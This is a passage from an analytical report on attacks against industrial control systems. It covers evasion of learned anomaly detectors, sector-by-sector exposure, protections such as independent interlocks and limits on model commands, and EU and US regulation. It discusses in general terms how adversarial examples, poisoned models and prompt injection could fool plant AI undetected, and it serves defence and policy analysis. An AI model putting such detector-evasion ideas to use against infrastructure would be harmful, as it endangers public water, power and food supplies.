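A successful attack on a detector raises no alarm, so the absence of such attacks from the record proves little. The phishing study has the same weakness, because it covered only pages the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have looked safe and would not have been in the sample.

Recent events give this reply some support. The second wave of July attacks affected devices in more than two dozen countries but did not become public until the end of the year, and Dragos found it only because somebody published the evidence. The attack on the second Polish power plant took eight months to become public. A small, deliberate loss of quality, like the 3 per cent error in the *Baiting AI* experiment, would be easier to miss than either of these, because engineers would probably blame a worn valve.

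How much the silence proves depends on how many attacks there have been. If k attacks have taken place and each has a chance d of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that none has become public is

$$P(\text{none public}) = (1-d)^k$$

If d is 20 per cent, the chance that every attack stays secret is about one in two for three attacks and about one in 800 for thirty. Nobody knows the real value of d, and attacks by the same group are not independent, since one discovery can expose them all. Still, no case has become public, so widespread use of these methods is unlikely, though a well-funded government could have carried out a few careful attacks without being discovered.

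Many of the known victims probably had no machine-learning model to attack. A small town whose PLC is connected to the internet through a mobile modem, for example, is unlikely to run a learned anomaly detector. The best targets for adversarial machine learning are large plants with good monitoring, where an investigation would also be most likely to find such an attack.

Even there, proving it would be difficult. If a detector raised no alarm during an attack, an investigator would have to work out whether someone designed the readings to fool it or it simply missed the attack, as detectors in many of the laboratory tests did before anyone tried to evade them. The investigator would need the exact readings the detector received, a separate record of what the equipment was doing, and a copy of the model as it was that day. Plants that retrain their detectors every week and keep only the latest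 version would not have that copy.

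## Which sectors are most exposed, and what protects them

The most exposed sector depends on the kind of attack. Attackers could easily reach the PLCs that small towns lost control of in July 2026, but those towns probably had no machine-learning model to attack. Many new cars use learned models to recognise road signs, but outsiders can rarely send commands to a car's brakes.

Five questions help compare sectors. Can outsiders reach the controls? Does a learned model influence them? How quickly does an error cause harm? Is there an independent barrier, such as the tank's float switch? How fast can people take over or recover? A good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. If a tank takes six hours to overflow, for example, even a slow operator has time to close the valve by hand.

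### Counting exposed devices

Estimates of how many industrial devices anyone can contact over the internet vary widely. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, counted about 134,000 in early 2026, including over 40,000 in the United States (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). Its total was 4 per cent higher than in 2024. The security company Bitsight found around 180,000 a month in 2025 (Umbelino, *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, 2026), while Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) found nearly 70,000.

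Much of the difference probably comes from the counting methods. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) compares counts of one manufacturer's equipment in the United States. Censys reported 2,945 internet addresses at the end of July, while Cheek's employer, the security company Flare, found 1,610 over roughly the same period. Both figures count addresses rather than sites. In a sample of 434 addresses, many were next to each other and gave identical responses, which suggests several devices in one place. Cheek estimates that the 434 represent about 285 installations. At that ratio, the 2,945 addresses would be about 1,900 installations.

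About a third of the devices in the Censys data were mobile modems with a controller behind them, and some were decoys that imitate industrial equipment. A real, exposed controller may also have a strong password or control nothing important. The counts cover devices an attacker could try to break into, whether or not the attempt would succeed.

The protocols that exposed devices use give a rough idea of their sector. Over half of the exposed devices that Censys found in the United States in 2024 used protocols for controlling buildings, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)*. The other 18,000 or so were more likely to control industrial equipment. Buildings probably have the most exposed devices, but a wrong temperature in an office usually does less harm than a wrong chlorine dose in a water supply.

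### Seven sectors compared

The ratings below are judgements based on these counts, recorded attacks, laboratory tests and official warnings. They describe a typical operator, and some operators in every sector will be much better or worse protected.

| Sector | Can outsiders reach the controls? | Does a learned model influence them? | How quickly does an error cause harm? | Is there an independent barrier? | How fast can people take over or recover? |
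|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Often, through mobile modems | Rarely | Usually hours | Sometimes, such as float switches and water tests | Hours, if staff can run the pumps by hand |
| Electricity | Sometimes, especially at small sites | Often, through forecasts | Seconds to hours | Usually, such as protective relays | Minutes to days |
| Manufacturing | Sometimes, often through office networks | Sometimes, through cameras and process software | Milliseconds to months | Usually for dangerous machines, less often for quality | Hours to weeks |
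| Food and cold storage | Often | Rarely | Hours | Sometimes, such as separate thermometers | Hours, but spoiled food is lost |
| Drug production and health care | Unclear | Sometimes, through laboratory and diagnostic software | Minutes to weeks | Usually for drugs, varies in hospitals | Weeks for a lost batch |
| Transport | Rarely for cars, sometimes for ships | Often in new cars | Seconds | Usually a driver or crew | Seconds, if they are paying attention |
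| Buildings | Often | Sometimes, through heating and cooling | Usually hours | Usually, such as thermal cut-outs | Minutes to hours |

An August 2026 warning from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA supports some of these ratings. Its list of main targets covers five of the seven sectors in the table, but not health care or transport. The warning concerned one manufacturer's PLCs, so the list may partly reflect which sectors use them.

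Food storage would deserve its high rating for reach even without the European supermarket attacks. Umbelino reports that Jordan's National Cybersecurity Center confirmed in March 2026 that it had stopped an attack on the country's wheat silos. The attackers, whom Jordan linked to Iran, tried to spoil the national reserve by changing the temperature. A country may need months to replace its grain, compared with the days a supermarket needs to restock a freezer.

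The ratings for drug production and health care are the least certain, because the device counts do not identify factories or hospitals. Drug factories can cope better with an interruption because they can hold back a doubtful batch while staff investigate, whereas a hospital may have patients who cannot wait until a machine is working again.

The evidence for the answers about learned models is also thin. Deloitte's survey of manufacturers did not cover water utilities or supermarkets. The main evidence for those sectors is indirect and comes from the recorded attacks, in which the equipment followed ordinary settings rather than learned models.

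### Why the two rankings differ

The second question, whether a plant uses machine learning, does not affect the ranking for ordinary intrusions. It matters most for adversarial machine learning, which requires a model to attack. The first question also changes for these attacks, because the attacker needs to reach the model's inputs, which may be much easier or much harder to reach than the controls.

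| Exposure | Ordinary intrusion | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Water, food and cold storage | Transport |
| Middle | Buildings, manufacturing, electricity | Electricity, manufacturing, drug production and health care |
| Lower | Transport, drug production and health care | Buildings, water, food and cold storage |

Transport comes first in the second column because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, although such stickers rarely fooled the commercial cars that researchers tested. Electricity ranks above water because grid operators depend on demand forecasts, which use outside weather data. A large water utility with a learned anomaly detector would rank higher than water does in the table.

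Sabin reports that AI mainly makes existing weaknesses easier to exploit, so AI-assisted attacks follow the pattern in the first column. AI should therefore make the most exposed water utilities and cold stores more attractive targets, even if they never buy an AI product.

Electricity would probably rank first by worst-case damage, which neither column measures, because a long blackout would also stop water pumps, freezers and hospital equipment.

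### Protections that work against several kinds of attack

Some protections limit the damage whether an attacker uses a stolen password, a falsified sensor reading or a poisoned model, so plant operators do not need to predict which it will be.

#### Taking controllers off the internet

Removing a controller from the internet closes the route that the mass campaigns of 2026 mostly relied on. It also removes one way to falsify the data that a model receives. A remote pump station may still need a mobile connection, but the owner can put the controller behind a gateway that checks who is connecting.

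Nobody has run a controlled trial of this, so the evidence comes from how attackers got in. It is still fairly strong, because attackers who rely on scanning cannot easily find a controller that does not respond. Owners are acting slowly, though. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) tracked four kinds of device that had interested Iranian attackers. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number exposed fell by 30.9 per cent for one kind but only 2.8 per cent for another.

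This protection does little against insiders. Dragos' *US Water & Wastewater Cyber Threat Perspective* counts 27 publicly disclosed cyber events at American water organisations between 2006 and 2023. Only three affected operations, and insiders with authorised remote access caused two of those. A utility therefore also has to limit what each account can do and close accounts when people leave.

#### Separating networks

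If the office and the plant share a network, someone who steals an office password may be able to reach the pumps. Dragos found that many American water utilities need better separation between the two. A firewall can restrict the traffic between them, while a one-way gateway lets data travel only out of the plant. The gateway also stops engineers from controlling the plant remotely through that connection, and updates have to arrive some other way, which can still bring in an infected laptop or a poisoned model. Even so, stricter separation would have stopped the attacker in Monterrey from trying passwords.

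#### Barriers that use different data

A safety interlock helps only if an attack on the controls does not disable it too:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{controls fail}) \times P(\text{interlock fails} \mid \text{controls fail})$$

Suppose the tank's float switch fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If it is independent of the controls, it prevents 99 out of 100 overflows that the attacker would otherwise cause. If the interlock instead reads the level sensor that the attacker has falsified, it will almost always fail to stop the overflow, however reliable the device is.

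The best real example is the independent monitoring at the French blood service, though it is only one case. According to the August warning, the PLCs that attackers are targeting include models designed for safety functions. This is a reason to prefer simple, separate devices such as mechanical float switches, which an attacker cannot reprogram over a network.

Each interlock protects against a particular danger. A switch that prevents an overflow does not stop an attacker from emptying the tank, and neither a float switch nor a thermal cut-out would detect a medicine that is 3 per cent too weak.

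#### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation kept water systems running during the July attacks, although, according to Cheek, the attackers briefly shut down the well and treatment plant in the town of Braham.

Manual operation requires valves that staff can turn, gauges that do not depend on the PLC and enough people to visit each site. Staff also need a clean copy of the control program to restore the equipment afterwards. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so a plant should practise manual operation more often as it automates.

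Manual operation works better for water systems than for power grids. A pump operator may have hours to react, but nobody can balance a grid by hand in the first seconds after a large power station fails. Sectors where harm comes quickly depend more on automatic barriers.

#### Limiting what a model can command

When a model controls equipment, the PLC can restrict its commands to a safe range:

$$u = \min\big(u_{\max},\ \max(u_{\min},\ u_{\text{model}})\big)$$

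Here u is the command the PLC carries out. If a model sets H, the level at which the tank's pump stops, the PLC could limit H to between 60 and 80 per cent of the tank's height. If the model outputs 120 per cent, the PLC uses 80, whether the error came from evasion, poisoning, prompt injection or a programming mistake.

Most of the evidence for such limits comes from simulations, including those of the Cologne traffic lights and the factory that received false electricity prices. The limits do not help if the attacker can change them, as attackers did at the Israeli food plant, or if the level reading is false. A model can also do damage within the limits, for example by switching a pump on and off so often that it wears out.

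### Why small operators lack these protections

Many small operators do not know their equipment is exposed. A contractor may have installed a modem years ago without recording it. The American agencies warn that owners who rely on outside firms may not realise they are at risk. According to Censys, about 70 per cent of exposed industrial devices are on consumer and mobile networks. Public records for these devices often show only the phone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump station may have no way to contact its owner.

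Contacting owners seems to help when it is possible. Censys (2024) reported that nearly half of the exposed water-system screens it had identified let outsiders use them without logging in. Censys describes working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to secure hundreds of water operators' screens.

An operator who checks for exposed equipment only once may miss it. Flare found 1,512 of the manufacturer's devices in one snapshot but 2,810 over a month, because many went offline and came back. If a device is online half the time, a single check has a 50 per cent chance of missing it, while five checks at unrelated times have only about a 3 per cent chance of all missing it.

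Replacing old equipment is expensive. Industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to Umbelino, and many of the protocols it uses have no built-in way to check who sent a command. Almost all of these protocols have secure versions, but few operators use them, partly because they often require new hardware and regular maintenance of digital certificates. Sabin writes that cuts to federal cybersecurity resources and uncertainty about grants have made the problem worse for American communities. St. George (2026) reports in *Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms* that local leaders have asked Congress for help.

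Working through contractors may be the cheapest way to improve security. Umbelino points out that a contractor who sets up a device badly at one site has probably done the same at others. That contractor could fix them all with one procedure, whereas hundreds of towns would otherwise each have to find an expert.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies mainly concerns plants that are adding machine learning or language models. It advises them to consider first whether an established tool would do the job. If they still want AI, it advises them to list every AI component and every system that relies on it, then test the AI on equipment that is not in production.

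The agencies also want plants to set a performance threshold below which they stop using a model and return the process to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should learn to check the model's output against other sensors and their own observations, and contracts should let the operator turn AI features off.

Another recommendation is to record a model's inputs and outputs and log its actions under a separate identity, so that an investigator could distinguish them from an employee's. If an intruder could not edit the records, they would also provide some of the evidence needed to prove that someone had deliberately fooled a detector.

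The advice is sensible but much easier for large companies to follow. Senior managers, AI specialists, plant engineers and cybersecurity staff are supposed to share responsibility, but a small utility may have one person doing all of these jobs. The advice is also voluntary. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems, that AI may not meet industrial safety standards, and that methods for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for a plant.

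According to the guidance, when AI directly influences the controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Human approval therefore works best for slow decisions, such as changing tomorrow's set point, while fast control loops need automatic limits.

### Which laws apply now

Most of the relevant European rules do not fully apply yet, and the American rules for water utilities are weak.

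| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it largely leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Existing systems, and AI with no safety role |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply, most others start in December 2027 | Older products, and how owners connect them |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 | Existing machines, and sabotage that endangers nobody |
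| US Safe Drinking Water Act | Applies | The smallest utilities, and specific security measures |

#### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 deals most directly with adversarial machine learning. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's official summary, *Article 15*, lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks these systems need protection from.

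The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days before that date. The new date for AI in critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). AI that forms part of a regulated product has until 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026). However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

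A private plant that installs a model in 2027 might therefore use it for many years without having to meet Article 15. It is also unclear whether retraining a detector every week counts as a significant change to its design.

The European Union's AI law covers only some industrial AI. For critical infrastructure, its high-risk category covers safety components in areas such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food storage. Under the amending regulation, AI used solely for purposes such as optimising performance or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that looks for misshapen biscuits would therefore probably not count as a safety component, but one that checks car brakes might.

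An introductory passage in the original Act also states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An anomaly detector that only looks for intruders would therefore probably fall outside Article 15, even though researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can fool such detectors. There would be a stronger case for covering a detector that also shuts down dangerous equipment.

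Where Article 15 does apply, it requires an "appropriate level" of robustness without giving a number. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Until these exist, a manufacturer cannot easily tell whether a detector that catches 70 per cent of attacks is good enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards that will support them.

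#### Products and machines

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products whether or not they contain AI, so it is more relevant to freezer controllers and most PLCs. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. Their main duties, including secure default settings and security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. The cybersecurity requirements overlap considerably with those of Article 15, according to Bauer Group's *Accuracy, Robustness, Cybersecurity*.

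The Act could make new controllers harder to break into with a default password. But most of its duties do not apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. It also does not stop a shop from connecting a secure controller carelessly. Medical devices, cars and aircraft come under separate laws.

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-related controls against deliberate corruption as well as accidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that AI in machines will fall under this regulation instead of the AI Act's full set of high-risk rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

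Until then, a new factory robot will have to meet the general safety requirements but not the detailed AI ones. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI under the regulation are not yet available. The regulation protects people's health and safety, so it offers less protection against an attacker who makes a machine produce weak parts that look normal.

#### American water utilities

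The Safe Drinking Water Act requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computer systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. It does not require them to take a PLC off the internet or install an independent interlock. The smallest utilities, often the least able to protect themselves, are exempt from the assessment.

During the Biden administration, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity measures, but Sabin reports that it withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. On 10 August 2026, two Democratic senators introduced a bill to set standards for water utilities. Willson (2026) reports in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that Republicans and the industry have long opposed such standards. TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*, which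 appears to describe the same bill, says the bill would give the EPA more money and tools for cybersecurity assessments. Assessments would help towns find modems they do not know about, but the towns would still need money to replace or secure them.

#### Whether regulation reduces exposure

A little evidence from Europe suggests that stronger rules might help. According to Censys, Europe's share of the world's exposed industrial devices fell from 36.5 per cent in 2024 to 32 per cent in early 2026. The number of exposed devices there fell from roughly 47,000 to 43,000, while the number elsewhere rose. Censys suggests that NIS2, an EU law that requires larger organisations in important sectors to manage cybersecurity risks, may have contributed, but does not claim to have shown this.

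France, Italy and Belgium accounted for about 85 per cent of the fall in Europe's share. An EU-wide law alone would not explain such a concentrated improvement, so national campaigns or a few large operators may have mattered more. The improvement was also far from complete, since attackers still reached refrigeration controllers across France in October.
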